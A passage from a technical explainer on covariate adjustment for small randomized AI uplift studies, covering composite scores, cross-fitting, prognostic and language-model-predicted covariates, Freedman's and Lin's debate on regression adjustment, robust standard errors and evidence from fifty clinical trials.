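| Unadjusted | 0% | 1 | 2.10 | ±14.1 points |
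| Five separate items | 30% | 0.99 | 2.16 | ±14.4 points |
| One composite score | 25% | 0.80 | 2.11 | ±12.6 points |

The improvement is equivalent to adding about five participants. The study is still very imprecise, and no covariate the team is likely to have would change that. But using the score has almost no downside, and even one that explained just 7% of the outcome variance would give as much precision as adjusting for the five items separately.

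If the shares of variance explained stay the same, adjusting for the five separate items gives a more precise estimate than adjusting for the score once the study has more than about 64 people. Above that size, estimating four extra coefficients reduces precision by less than explaining five more percentage points of the variance increases it.

### How to build a score

The team has to set the weights without using the study's outcomes. The simplest method is to weight every item equally. The team puts the items on the same scale by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and then adds them up.

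A composite score that weights its items equally can explain most of the variance that the best possible weights would. Suppose that the five items are uncorrelated with each other and have correlations of 0.36, 0.30, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.10 with the outcome. The best possible weights would explain 30% of the variance in the outcome, which is the sum of the squared correlations. Equal weights would explain 25%, which is the square of the summed correlations divided by five (1.12²/5). The team still needs to know the direction of each item, because counting the third item backwards would reduce the share to 9%.

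Experts can also rate difficulty or expertise directly, as METR's developers did with their forecasts. Like the developers, they should not know which condition a person or task received or what the outcome was. Averaging several raters' ratings helps because their individual errors partly cancel. If each rater's ratings correlate at 0.4 with the outcome and at 0.5 with every other rater's, the average of four raters' ratings correlates at 0.51 with the outcome. This raises the share of outcome variance explained from 16% to 26%, and the analysis still has only one covariate.

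A pretest measures performance on a task similar to the study's. Like a composite, it captures the skills that matter for the task in one score, but nobody has to choose weights for them. It is often the most informative covariate available, though it takes participants' time and could teach them something about the task.

The fourth option is to fit the weights to earlier data, as in the simulation. Medicine has many such scores. Branders and colleagues cite the Nottingham Prognostic Index for breast cancer, which combines the tumour's size, its grade and whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes. Earlier data for an uplift study could come from a pilot or a previous round, even one where everyone worked without AI, since the score only needs to predict how well people do.

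However, a small pilot gives poor weights. For the five items above, weights fitted by least squares to 20 pilot participants would produce a score that explains about 19% of the variance, which is less than equal weights would explain. It would take roughly 50 earlier participants to do better. Few AI uplift studies have that many on the same task, so equal weights or expert ratings will usually be the sensible choice.

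### Fitting the weights on the study's own outcomes

If a team without earlier data fits the weights on the 20 participants' own results, and then adjusts for the resulting score as if it were a single covariate, it loses the precision that the score was supposed to preserve.

Suppose first that the team fits the weights in a regression that includes treatment. Adjusting for the resulting score then gives exactly the same estimate as adjusting for the five items separately. But the software counts one coefficient for the score instead of five, so it reports an interval that is too narrow.

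If the team leaves treatment out when it fits the weights, the estimated effect of AI will be biased. Even five useless items would explain about 26% of the variance in 20 people's outcomes by chance. Those outcomes include any effect of AI, and the items are also correlated with assignment by chance, so the fitted score absorbs part of the effect. With useless items and a moderate effect, the estimate would be about a fifth too small on average. The interval would be about 9% narrower, so the analysis would look about as successful as the one with the genuine composite.

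The solution is to keep each person's own outcome out of their own prediction. Gagnon-Bartsch, Sales and colleagues (2021), in *Precise Unbiased Estimation in Randomized Experiments using Auxiliary Observational Data*, describe how to do this by leaving out one person at a time. For each participant i, the researchers fit a model on everyone else and predict i's outcome with treatment and without it. When each person has an even chance of treatment, they average the two predictions to get m̂ᵢ and estimate

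effect = average of Uᵢ(Yᵢ − m̂ᵢ)

where Uᵢ is 2 for people who received the treatment and −2 for people who did not.

Errors in the predictions add noise to the estimate but no bias, because they cancel on average. If m̂ᵢ is 5 points too high, it lowers person i's contribution by 10 points if they land in the AI group and raises it by 10 points if they land in the other group. Both are equally likely, because the prediction does not depend on i's assignment. In cross-fitting, the general version of this method, researchers divide the participants into several subsets, often five, and predict each subset's outcomes from a model fitted to the others.

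Leaving one person out still means fitting the weights to only 19 people instead of 20, so the predictions will be poor if there are many covariates. *Using Publicly Available Auxiliary Data to Improve Precision of Treatment Effect Estimation* (Mann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a real trial of a computer-based algebra course. The analysis covered 44 Texas schools in 22 matched pairs, with one school in each pair assigned to the course. The outcome was the percentage of students who passed the state mathematics test, and the state also published thousands of other facts about each school.

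| Adjustment | Estimated variance | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.82 | 1 |
| Previous year's pass rate | 5.66 | 0.58 |
| All covariates, with the model fitted inside the trial | 8.03 | 0.82 |
| One score fitted on about 2,900 other schools | 4.13 | 0.42 |

The model in the third row had access to the previous year's pass rate and all the other covariates, and was fitted with one pair left out at a time. It did worse than adjusting for the pass rate alone, because 44 schools were too few to learn which of the thousands of covariates mattered. The same kind of model, fitted on about 2,900 schools outside the trial, produced the best result. Its gain in precision over adjusting for the pass rate was equivalent to adding 37% more schools. The variances are estimated from only 22 pairs, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the order of the results fits the theory well.

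### Scores from people outside the study

Online tutoring platforms have run the broadest tests of scores from outside data. ASSISTments, a platform for mathematics homework, lets researchers randomise students between two versions of an exercise. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues describe a typical experiment with 294 students, in which the estimated effect on homework completion had a standard error of about four percentage points. The platform also has records of many thousands of students who did similar exercises but were not in the experiment.

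Sales, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues (2023), in *Using Auxiliary Data to Boost Precision in the Analysis of A/B Tests*, trained neural networks on the records of 193,218 such students. They used the networks' predictions as covariates in 227 two-condition comparisons from 68 experiments. Compared with unadjusted analyses, this improved precision as much as adding about 20% more participants on average, and 50% to 80% more in some cases. The average gain over machine-learning adjustment that used only the experiments' own data was about 10%.

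A gain of 20% corresponds to a relative efficiency of about 0.83. That is close to the 0.80 of the invented score in the 20-person example, but achieving it took records of nearly 200,000 people. Outcomes on a tutoring platform may be hard to predict.

In medicine, this approach is called prognostic covariate adjustment, or PROCOVA. Schuler, Walsh and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment* and tried it on a finished Alzheimer's trial. All of them worked at Unlearn.AI, which builds prediction models for clinical trials. The trial had given 238 patients the fatty acid DHA and 164 a placebo, and measured how much their scores on a cognitive test worsened over 18 months.

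The researchers first trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on data from 6,919 patients in other studies. They used it to predict each trial patient's decline from 37 baseline characteristics. The 95% interval for the effect was ±2.02 points without adjustment, ±1.72 after adjusting for the 37 characteristics, and ±1.69 after also adjusting for the predicted decline. The researchers found no significant benefit from DHA in any of the analyses.

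The score added very little here because 402 patients were enough to adjust for 37 covariates directly, and a score made from those same covariates can only add information about non-linear relationships. In a trial of 50 people, adjusting for 37 separate covariates would multiply the variance by 4.7 before any gain from the adjustment, so replacing them with a score would be essential. The main comparison did not test the score alone, so we can't tell from it how well the score would have replaced the covariates.

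The reported interval of ±1.72 may also be too narrow. The regression included an interaction between treatment and each covariate, so it had about 76 coefficients for 402 patients. Schuler and colleagues seem to have used a standard error that doesn't correct for the number of coefficients. HC1, a simple correction they mention, would widen the interval to about ±1.91.

Schuler and colleagues also calculated how much smaller the trial could have been. In the outside data, the model's predictions correlated at 0.44 with actual decline, so adjusting for them would have reduced the required sample from 402 to 321. The best single baseline measurement, part of the same cognitive test, correlated at 0.39. By the usual 1 − ρ² rule, adjusting for that measurement alone would have reduced the sample to about 341. Using almost 7,000 records and a machine-learning model would therefore have reduced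 the sample by only about 20 more patients than adjusting for one well-chosen covariate.

### Scores predicted by language models

A team with a new task has no outside records for it, but it could ask a language model to predict how each participant will do. If the model has not seen any of the study's outcomes, its prediction is an ordinary covariate and needs no cross-fitting. In *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*, Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2026) recommend using such predictions routinely, although the gains in their own tests were mostly small.

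In two survey experiments with 600 people each, researchers gave GPT-5.4 a long profile of every participant, based on the person's answers to 500 earlier questions. The model predicted how the person would respond to each version of a question. Adjusting for its predictions reduced the variance by 13.7% in an experiment on green energy and by 2.1% in one on organ donation. In an email marketing experiment with about 43,000 customers, the reduction was 1.1%, less than half the reduction from a simple regression on the customers' purchase history. In a sample of 5,000 users of an online platform, the reduction was 1.3%, compared with 15.5% from adjusting for each user's own past behaviour.

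Arbour and colleagues say that adjusting for predictions in this way does no harm, because the regression gives useless predictions a coefficient near zero. That is true in large samples, but in a study of 20 people, estimating even one coefficient multiplies the variance by 17/16. The green-energy predictions had a correlation of 0.37 with actual answers, so adjusting for them in such a study would still make the variance about 8% lower. The organ-donation predictions had a correlation of only 0.13, and adjusting for them would make it about 4% higher.

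In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) had more success with text. They reanalysed an experiment that had made randomly chosen scientific papers free to read and counted their citations three years later. The original covariates included little about a paper's content, so the researchers gave GPT-4o mini the titles and abstracts. In another study, the model's direct predictions had been too similar to be useful, so this time they showed it two papers at a time and asked which would get more citations, which was better written, which was more novel and so on. A paper's score on each question was the number of comparisons it won.

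Adding these scores improved precision in all five journals. The largest gain, for 393 papers in *Science*, was equivalent to having almost 50% more papers. The same method gave no gain in a study of 1,003 defendants, where the model relied on criminal history to predict who would be arrested again, but criminal history did not predict rearrest. In a study of about 19,000 algebra students who had all taken a pretest, the gain was equivalent to having 3% more students. These results suggest that language models are most useful for turning text into a number, and add little when there is a good pretest.

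The citation result may be flawed because the papers date from 2007, and the model may have learned during training which of them became famous. Its predictions would then depend partly on outcomes that the treatment could have affected, and adjusting for those predictions could bias the estimate. Lowe and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the ten scores for qualities such as writing improved precision more than the citation score did. This is weak evidence, since it compares ten covariates with one, and the citation score was the best single predictor in every journal. A new uplift study with unpublished tasks and results would avoid the problem.

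### When a score transfers badly

A score built on one group may predict poorly in another. Schuler and colleagues simulated this with 10,000 outside records and trials of 500 people. When the outside group resembled the trial, adding the score to ten covariates reduced the average squared error of the estimated effect from 0.051 to 0.017. When the groups' characteristics only partly overlapped, the error barely changed, from 0.050 to 0.049. When the outside data measured a related outcome instead of the trial's own, adding the score reduced the error from 0.050 to 0.038, a smaller improvement than in the first case.

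A mismatch does not always matter. Sales and colleagues deliberately built an outside group that they believed to be mostly white and Asian boys, used it to predict outcomes for other students, and found that the predictions still improved precision. The score needs to put people in roughly the right order. If it is 20 points too high for everyone, or spreads people out twice as much as it should, the regression corrects for this when it is fitted.

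That protection disappears if researchers subtract the predictions from the outcomes without estimating a coefficient. If predictions and outcomes have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, subtraction multiplies the variance by 2(1 − ρ), which reduces it only when ρ is above 0.5, and few scores are that good. Arbour and colleagues found that subtracting the full prediction from the outcomes raised the variance by 36% in the organ-donation experiment and by 8% in the green-energy one. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) also starts from the premise that such predictions are typically biased, and includes a correction in its method.

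Using predictions in place of real outcomes is even worse. When Arbour and colleagues used predictions to fill in how each person would have responded to the other version of the question, the estimated effect on organ donation was −28 percentage points, compared with +4 from the participants' real answers.

The remaining risk is that a team will count on a good score and recruit too few people. If the Alzheimer's trial had recruited 321 patients and the predictions had turned out to be useless, its power would have been about 71% instead of 80%. Smith, Fakhouri and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes*, suggest checking the score partway through, without revealing who received which treatment, and recruiting more people if it is predicting outcomes less well than expected.

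This safeguard would not help much in a study of 20 people. Halfway through, the check would use only ten people, and a true correlation of 0.5 could easily be estimated as anything from about −0.2 to 0.9. A team planning a study that small should choose its sample size as if it had no score.

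## Freedman's objection and Lin's reply, tested on a college experiment

The formulas so far assume that the treatment has the same effect on everyone and that a covariate predicts the outcome equally well in both groups, but random assignment guarantees neither. In 2008, the statistician David Freedman analyzed regression adjustment assuming only random assignment, and found three ways it can go wrong. Winston Lin replied that small changes to the regression solve most of the problem in large samples. Those changes add coefficients, so in a study of 30 people they can lose more precision than they gain.

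### What random assignment does not guarantee

*On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments* (Freedman, 2008) uses a model that Jerzy Neyman proposed in 1923. Each participant has one fixed outcome for each condition, such as a score with AI and a score without it, and the researchers see only one of them. Only the assignment of participants to conditions is random. The model allows the effect to differ from person to person and does not assume a linear relationship between outcomes and the covariate.

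Under this model, the adjusted estimate can be biased in small samples. It equals the raw difference minus a correction, which is a slope times the gap between the groups' covariate averages. If the slope were fixed in advance, the estimate would be unbiased, because the gap averages zero over all possible assignments. But researchers estimate the slope from the same people, so it also depends on who landed in which group. If the slope tends to be high when the gap is positive, the correction no longer averages zero. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the standard error in proportion to 1/√n, so the bias matters less as a study grows.

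Freedman illustrates the bias with six subjects. One receives treatment A, one receives B and four receive C. Everyone's outcome would be 1 point higher under B than under A, and 2 points higher under C than under A. He reports that the adjusted estimate of B's advantage over A averages −1.386 instead of +1. However, he counted only 15 possible assignments. There are 30, because the two people outside group C can be assigned to A and B in either order. Over all 30, the estimate averages exactly +1. The estimate of C's advantage over A is biased, averaging about 0.7 instead of 2. The example is extreme, since only the four people in group C provide information about the slope.

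Second, the usual standard error can be wrong at any sample size, because its formula assumes outcomes are equally noisy in every group. In another of Freedman's examples, half the subjects receive B and a quarter each receive A and C. The true variance of the comparison between A and C is 6/n. The usual formula also uses the data from B, even though B is not part of this comparison. It gives 8/n when outcomes vary equally in all three groups, and 5/n when B's outcomes have a quarter of the variance of the others.

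Third, adjustment can make the estimate noisier, even in a very large study with a covariate that predicts the outcome.

### How unequal groups lose precision

Suppose the researchers in the 40-person trial give AI to 32 people and withhold it from eight. The task is so hard without AI that skill doesn't affect people's scores, but with AI, each additional standard deviation on the skills test adds 9 points to a person's score. By chance, the AI group's average on the skills test is half a standard deviation higher than the other group's.

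To estimate the average effect for all 40 people, the researchers should adjust each group's average result to what it would have been if the group had the same average test score as the whole sample. The AI group makes up most of the sample, so its average test score is only 0.1 standard deviations above the overall average. At 9 points per standard deviation, its average result should come down by 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 points. The other group needs no correction, because skill didn't affect its results.

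The usual regression fits one slope for everyone, weighting each group's slope by the group's size, which gives 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2 points per standard deviation. It therefore subtracts 0.5 × 7.2 = 3.6 points, four times the correct amount. Without any adjustment, the error would have been only 0.9 points.

| Analysis | Slope | Correction for the half-deviation lead | Large-sample standard error |
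|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Usual regression | 7.2 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Best single slope | 1.8 | 0.9 | 5.9 |

The relative efficiency of the usual regression is about 1.12, and it would stay the same regardless of how many people the researchers recruited at the same 80:20 split. The best slope reverses the usual regression's weights, putting 0.2 on the AI group's slope and 0.8 on the other group's, because the smaller group usually lies further from the overall average and needs a larger correction.

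With 20 people in each group, both sets of weights are one half, so the usual regression finds the best slope. That slope corrects the AI group by too little and the other group by too much, and the two errors cancel. Freedman himself proved that in a study with two groups of equal size, adjustment cannot reduce precision in large samples, and that the usual standard error is then either right or too large. Lin (2012) points out in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data* that many summaries of Freedman's critique omit these results.

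The usual regression can improve precision even when the groups are unequal. If AI had instead made skill irrelevant, so that the 9-point slope applied only to the eight people without AI, the regression would still have improved precision, though by less than half as much as the best slope. Lin derives from Freedman's formulas that, with one covariate and two groups, the regression can reduce precision only if more than three quarters of the people are in one group or the covariate is more strongly related to the size of the effect than to the outcome itself. Meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee a loss. METR's developer trial met neither, because its two groups of tasks were similar in size and the forecasts predicted times about equally well in both.

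### Lin's reply

Lin's solution is to give each group its own slope. The regression becomes

Y = α + βZ + γ(X − X̄) + δZ(X − X̄) + ε

where X̄ is the covariate's average over everyone in the study. The slope is γ without AI and γ + δ with it. The product of treatment and covariate is an interaction, and the resulting β is often called the interacted estimator. Fitting a separate regression in each group, predicting everyone's outcome under both conditions and averaging the differences gives exactly the same answer.

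Subtracting X̄ is essential because β would otherwise be the effect for a person whose covariate equals zero. In a study that adjusts for years of laboratory experience, that would be the effect on complete beginners, which may be far from the average effect.

Lin explains the method with an old problem from survey sampling. A researcher wants to know the average area of a plant's leaves, but leaves are quicker to weigh than to measure. He weighs every leaf, measures the area of a few, and corrects their average area if they are lighter than the rest. In an experiment, the AI group's outcomes are a random sample of the outcomes all participants would have with AI, and the covariate corresponds to leaf weight. The other group's outcomes are a sample of those all participants would have without AI, and their average needs its own correction.

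Lin proves that, in large samples, the interacted estimator is at least as precise as both the unadjusted difference and the usual regression, even if the true relationship is not a straight line. The unadjusted difference is equivalent to an adjustment with slopes of zero, so the best slopes must do at least as well, and the estimated slopes approach the best ones as the sample grows. Estimating the slopes adds an error equal to the error in the slope times the gap in the covariate. Both factors shrink like 1/√n, so their product shrinks like 1/n and becomes negligible next to the standard error. The proof requires that the number of covariates stay fixed as the groups grow and that no outlier dominate.

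Lin's second result is that, in large samples, robust standard errors (also called Huber–White or sandwich standard errors) are either right or too large, with or without interactions. These standard errors use each person's own squared residual instead of assuming that the noise is equal for everyone. They can be too large because researchers never observe the same person under both conditions, so they cannot fully determine how much the effect varies between people.

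Lin tested the method on 1,000 simulated subjects whose outcomes curved steeply with the covariate, upwards under one treatment and mostly downwards under the other. With 750 subjects in the first group, the usual regression raised the standard error from 0.093 to 0.171, while the interacted estimator reduced it to 0.081. With equal groups, both adjustments gave a standard error of 0.047, compared with 0.053 without adjustment.

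Lin acknowledges that earlier statisticians had proved similar results for people sampled at random from a larger population. His contribution was to prove them under Freedman's own assumptions. Freedman's first paper on the subject, *On regression adjustments to experimental data* (2008), warned that "almost anything can happen" when researchers use regression adjustment. Lin later called this too nihilistic, and his estimator has since become a standard answer. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) presents it as resolving this part of Freedman's critique.

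### The college experiment

Lin reanalysed an experiment by Angrist, Lang and Oreopoulos to check whether the large-sample results hold in a study of ordinary size. In 2005, a Canadian university campus randomly offered first-year students support services, money for good grades, both or neither. Lin compared 58 men offered both with 99 men offered only the services, to isolate the effect of adding the money. The outcome was first-year grade average, on a scale from 0 to 4, and the covariate was high-school grade average.

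| Analysis | Estimated effect of the money | Robust standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | −0.036 | 0.158 |
| Usual regression | −0.083 | 0.146 |
| With interaction | −0.081 | 0.146 |

None of these estimates is close to statistically significant. Lin considers the gain in precision small, because high-school grades predicted college grades only weakly. But adjustment reduced variance by about 14%, equivalent to adding roughly 25 students, and the university already had the data. Even with adjustment, the minimum detectable effect was about 0.4 grade points.

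Lin then assumed that the money had no effect on anyone and reassigned the 157 men at random 250,000 times. All three estimates averaged zero, and every type of 95% interval he tried contained the true value between 94.4% and 95.1% of the time. From the actual data, he estimated the bias of each adjustment at −0.0002 grade points, which is tiny compared with the standard error of 0.146.

This is good evidence that the approximations work with one covariate and 58 people in the smaller group, but it is a mild test of Freedman's objection. If the treatment affects nobody, the effect cannot vary with high-school grades, so omitting the interaction from the usual regression does no harm. The larger group also contained only 63% of the men, well below three quarters. The two adjustments performed equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the interacted one.

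### Thirty people and four covariates

Suppose an uplift study gives AI to 20 people, withholds it from 10, and measures four covariates. The usual regression has six coefficients: an intercept, the treatment effect and four slopes. Interacting treatment with each covariate adds four more slopes, for a total of ten coefficients. This is equivalent to fitting a separate regression in each group, so an intercept and four slopes have to be estimated from just the 10 people without AI, which leaves 5 degrees of freedom in that group.

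The same reasoning that gave the cost of each covariate in the usual regression also gives the cost of interactions. If the covariates are normally distributed and the effect is the same for everyone, the adjusted average of a group with m of the study's n people has an average variance of

σ²(1 − ν) × [1/m + p(n − m) / (nm(m − p − 2))]

where p is the number of covariates and ν is the explained share. The second term in the brackets is the cost of estimating the slopes. For the group of 20, it adds 0.005 to 0.05. For the group of ten, it adds 0.067 to 0.10, because m − p − 2 is only 4. Together, the slopes multiply the variance of the estimated effect by 1.48, compared with 1.17 in the usual regression. The four covariates must therefore explain 32% of the variance before interacted adjustment improves precision at all, and 15% without interactions.

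The table assumes a standard deviation of 15 points in each group. As in the 20-person example, the separate covariates explain slightly more than a composite score made from them.

| Analysis | Explained share | Relative efficiency | t multiplier | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0% | 1 | 2.05 | ±11.9 points |
| Four covariates | 30% | 0.82 | 2.06 | ±10.9 points |
| Four covariates with interactions | 30% | 1.03 | 2.28 | ±13.5 points |
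| One score | 25% | 0.78 | 2.05 | ±10.5 points |
| One score with interaction | 25% | 0.80 | 2.12 | ±11.1 points |

With four interacted covariates, the interval is wider than with no adjustment, even though the covariates explain 30% of the variance. The multiplier is larger in the interacted rows because the analysis estimates each group's noise separately, and the smaller group has few degrees of freedom.

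The benefit of interactions outweighs this drawback only if the effect varies enough with the covariates. Lin's large-sample formula for the usual regression's loss implies that the four covariates would have to predict differences in the effect with a standard deviation of about 20 points, which is larger than the standard deviation of the scores. For the single score, a difference in slope of about 7 points per standard deviation would be enough. The hard task in the earlier example, with slopes of 9 and 0, would meet that threshold.

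Lin also describes a weighted regression that needs no extra coefficients. Each person in the larger group gets a weight equal to the smaller group's share divided by the larger group's share, and each person in the smaller group gets the inverse. With 20 and 10 people, the weights are 0.5 and 2. The regression then fits one slope per covariate, and in large samples it is as precise as the interacted estimator. But it relies heavily on the smaller group to estimate that slope, so it doesn't solve the problem of having only ten people in that group.

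### Why robust standard errors run too small

Robust standard errors estimate noise from the squared residuals, but a fitted line lies closer to its own data than the true line does. A person's leverage, h, measures how strongly their outcome pulls the fitted line towards them. If everyone's noise has variance σ², that person's residual has variance σ²(1 − h).

The average leverage in a group is the number of coefficients divided by the number of people. With four interacted covariates, that is 5/20 in the group with AI and 5/10 in the group without. If everyone in the smaller group has a leverage of 0.5, their squared residuals are on average half as large as they should be, which makes the standard error for that group about 29% too small. The three common corrections enlarge the squared residuals in different ways. The last two columns show the average estimated variance as a percentage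 of the true variance, assuming equal leverage within each group.

| Version | Change to each squared residual | Group of 20 | Group of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected (HC0) | none | 75% | 50% |
| HC1 | multiply by n/(n − number of coefficients), here 1.5 | 113% | 75% |
| HC2 | divide by 1 − h | 100% | 100% |
| HC3 | divide by (1 − h)² | 133% | 200% |

HC1 applies the same correction to everyone, so it is still too small for the group that contributes most of the uncertainty. HC2 is right on average when the noise is equal. HC3 uses the error each person would have if the regression were fitted without them. This tends to make standard errors too large, and here the smaller group's would be about 41% too large. With no covariates, HC2 reduces to the formula that Neyman and Freedman preferred for the plain difference. In the college data, leverage was so low that the choice of version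 hardly mattered.

Leverage is rarely equal in practice. Someone with 20 years of experience in a group of near-beginners may have a leverage close to 1, so the fitted line passes close to their outcome and their residual is near zero however noisy that outcome is. Lei and Ding (2018), in *Regression adjustment in completely randomized experiments with a diverging number of covariates*, found in simulations that the uncorrected formula typically underestimates the variance when there are many covariates or a few very influential people.

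They also studied how many covariates Lin's estimator can handle as studies grow. If leverage is spread evenly, the usual normal-distribution intervals remain valid as long as the number of covariates grows more slowly than √n. With a correction for bias, it can grow almost as fast as n^(2/3). These results show that having more people than covariates is not enough for valid intervals, but because they are rates of growth, they do not mean that a study of 100 people can safely use ten covariates.

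Researchers can choose the t multiplier with the Satterthwaite method, which estimates the effective degrees of freedom. The estimate is about 8.5 with the four interacted covariates above.

### Removing the bias exactly

Freedman's remaining objection was the small-sample bias, which Lin's method could estimate only approximately. *Exact Bias Correction for Linear Adjustment of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Chang, Middleton and Aronow, 2021) derives a formula that removes this bias completely, whether or not the regression includes interactions. The formula estimates each source of bias from the study's own data and subtracts it. In large samples, the corrected estimate is as precise as the uncorrected one.

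They tested the correction on 24 simulated units, eight of them in the treatment group, with two covariates. The interacted regression again leaves 5 degrees of freedom in the smaller group. They designed the outcomes to make the bias large and calculated the results over every possible assignment. The table gives the root mean squared error, which combines bias and noise, for four of their six cases.

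| Covariates and effect | Unadjusted | Usual regression | Interacted | Interacted, bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, varying effect | 0.577 | 0.571 | 0.754 | 0.570 |
| First set, constant effect | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.489 | 0.408 |
| Second set, varying effect | 0.577 | 0.418 | 0.284 | 0.439 |
| Second set, constant effect | 0.433 | 0.097 | 0.164 | 0.239 |

With the first set of covariates, the interacted estimator was less accurate than no adjustment, and removing its bias fixed this. With the second set, removing the bias added so much noise that the estimator became less accurate overall. When the treatment effect was constant, the usual regression was more accurate than the interacted one with both sets.

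The intervals were also unreliable. In the last case, intervals from the interacted regression with HC2 and an ordinary t multiplier contained the true effect only 85% of the time, and the Satterthwaite method raised this to 95%. When the same two methods were applied to the corrected estimate, coverage was only 57% and 68%, because neither accounts for the noise that the correction adds. Chang and colleagues therefore recalculate the residuals after correcting the estimate, which brought coverage to 94%. They conclude that their work completely resolves Freedman's theoretical arguments. That is fair for the bias, but a researcher with 24 units usually cares more about total error.

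In less contrived data, the bias is probably too small to justify the correction. For the usual regression with one covariate, Lin gives its main part as

bias ≈ −(1/n) × average of (person's effect − average effect) × z²

where z is the covariate in standard deviations from its mean. The bias arises when people at both extremes of the covariate respond differently from people in the middle. Suppose that in the 30-person study, people two standard deviations from the average gain 15 points more than the average effect, and people in the middle gain 5 points less. If z is normally distributed, the bias is about a third of a point, compared with a standard error of more than 5 points. EGAP likewise cites simulations in which the bias tends to be negligible with more than 20 units.

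EGAP suggests post-stratification for researchers who still want an unbiased method. They divide participants into subgroups, such as novices and experts, compare the conditions within each subgroup, and average the differences, weighted by subgroup size. This is the interacted estimator with categories as covariates, and it is unbiased if every subgroup contains people from both conditions. With six experts among the 30 participants, there is about a 7% chance that no expert is assigned to the group of ten, in which case the conditions can't be compared among experts.

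### Which estimator to use

With two groups of equal or nearly equal size, the usual regression is the best default. Adding interactions to it doesn't help in large samples and does some harm in small ones. Lin's blog post *Regression adjustment in randomized experiments* gives much the same advice for studies with far fewer covariates than participants. HC2 standard errors with a Satterthwaite multiplier are a sensible choice at any sample size.

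When the groups are clearly unequal, whether to include interactions depends on the size of the smaller group. If the 30-person study had 60 and 30 people instead of 20 and 10, estimating the slopes for four covariates would multiply the variance by 1.08 with interactions and 1.05 without. At that size, interactions add little variance and protect against an effect that varies with the covariates. With ten people in the smaller group, the team should combine the covariates into one score and include an interaction only if it has good reason to expect a large difference in slope.

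Freedman showed that in studies with three or more groups, such as one that compares two AI models with no AI, the usual regression can lose precision even when the groups are equal in size. This happens because people in one group influence the slope used to compare the other two. Fitting a separate slope for each group avoids the problem if every group is large enough. Otherwise, the team can analyse each pair of groups on its own, and the usual regression then doesn't lose precision if the groups are equal in size.

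Lin and Freedman agree that researchers should present the unadjusted comparison first. Lin thinks the best remaining argument for this is that researchers can't get the unadjusted estimate by trying several sets of covariates and reporting the most favourable result. That is a good reason to publish both the unadjusted and adjusted estimates in a study of 30 people, where the choice of covariates can move the estimate by several points.

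## How much precision adjustment gained in fifty clinical trials

The gain from adjustment depends on the explained share, so a team planning a study needs to know how large that share usually is. Shao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?*, analyzed individual data from 50 clinical trials. Adjustment reduced the variance by a median of 13.3% for continuous outcomes, such as blood pressure, and 4.6% for binary ones, such as whether a patient died. Those gains are equivalent to having about 15% and 5% more participants.

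These gains are modest. A single covariate with a correlation of 0.36 with the outcome would produce the first and make confidence intervals about 7% narrower. A correlation of 0.21 would produce the second and make them about 2% narrower.

### Which trials and which methods

Shao and colleagues searched four public data repositories until they had 50 trials with usable data, a published paper and a health outcome. The trials had 29,094 participants, more than half of them in three trials. The median trial had 137 participants, not far from the median of 110 in Paskov and colleagues' interviews about uplift studies, and 17 trials had 100 or fewer. Most trials measured several outcomes, which gave 574 comparisons, 445 for continuous outcomes and 129 for binary ones. Comparisons from the same trial share participants and covariates, so together they provide less information than 574 independent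 comparisons would. Results for the primary outcomes alone were similar.

For each trial, the researchers collected the covariates that the original team had planned to use or had listed in its table of baseline characteristics. This gave between 3 and 42 covariates per trial. They then compared three ways to choose among them:

- use all of them
- use the three with the strongest correlation with the outcome, ignoring who received which treatment
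- use a standard set, consisting of the outcome's value before treatment, any factors used in the randomisation, age, sex and weight, where available

They combined each choice with several estimators, including the usual regression and Lin's interacted version. They also used inverse-probability weighting, which weights people so that the groups are more alike on the covariates. For binary outcomes, they also fitted a logistic regression, predicted each person's probability of the outcome under both conditions and averaged the differences. Targeted minimum loss estimation (TMLE) and debiased machine learning used predictions from a combination of regressions and tree-based models.

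### Gains in small and large trials

In trials with more than 500 people, the choice of method made little difference, but in smaller trials the simpler methods did better. When the researchers used all the covariates, the interacted regression and the weighting method sometimes lost precision in trials of up to 100 people, and the machine-learning methods were generally less precise than the usual regression. With only three covariates, the usual regression, the interacted regression and the weighting method performed about equally well at every sample size.

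One result conflicts with the formula that Branders and colleagues derived for the precision lost by adding covariates. For continuous outcomes, the usual regression with all covariates appeared to gain the most precision, and the advantage was largest in small trials. One of these small trials, of cognitive training for children, had 38 participants and 21 covariates. By the formula, adjusting for all 21 would improve precision only if they explained more than 60% of the variance.

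Part of the gain is probably an artifact of how the variance was estimated. Shao and colleagues compared estimated variances, and the robust formula they describe has no small-sample correction. They warn that robust standard errors may be inaccurate in small samples. With 23 coefficients and 38 children, the average leverage is 0.61, so if every child had the same leverage, the estimated variance would be about 39% of the true variance. The standard error would then be 37% too small, and a treatment with no effect would look statistically significant more than a fifth of the time.

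Choosing the three strongest covariates also makes the results look better than they are. If a trial of 50 people had 20 covariates unrelated to the outcome, the best three would appear to explain about a fifth of the variance by chance. The standard set is the most trustworthy of the three sets because nobody looked at the outcomes to choose it. Adjusting for it gained slightly less precision than adjusting for the best three, but the average gain was positive at every sample size.

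Binary outcomes gain less from adjustment because they discard information. Suppose a covariate has a correlation of 0.6 with a normally distributed score, so it explains 36% of the score's variance. If the researchers record only whether each person scored above the median, the correlation falls to 0.48 and the explained share to 23%. The 4.6% median also includes methods that did poorly. The usual regression with the standard set reduced the variance of binary outcomes by a median of 10.6%.

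Adjustment moved estimates up about as often as down, as expected if it only removes chance imbalance. With a 13.3% reduction in variance, the estimate should typically move by about a third of a standard error.

### How often significance changed

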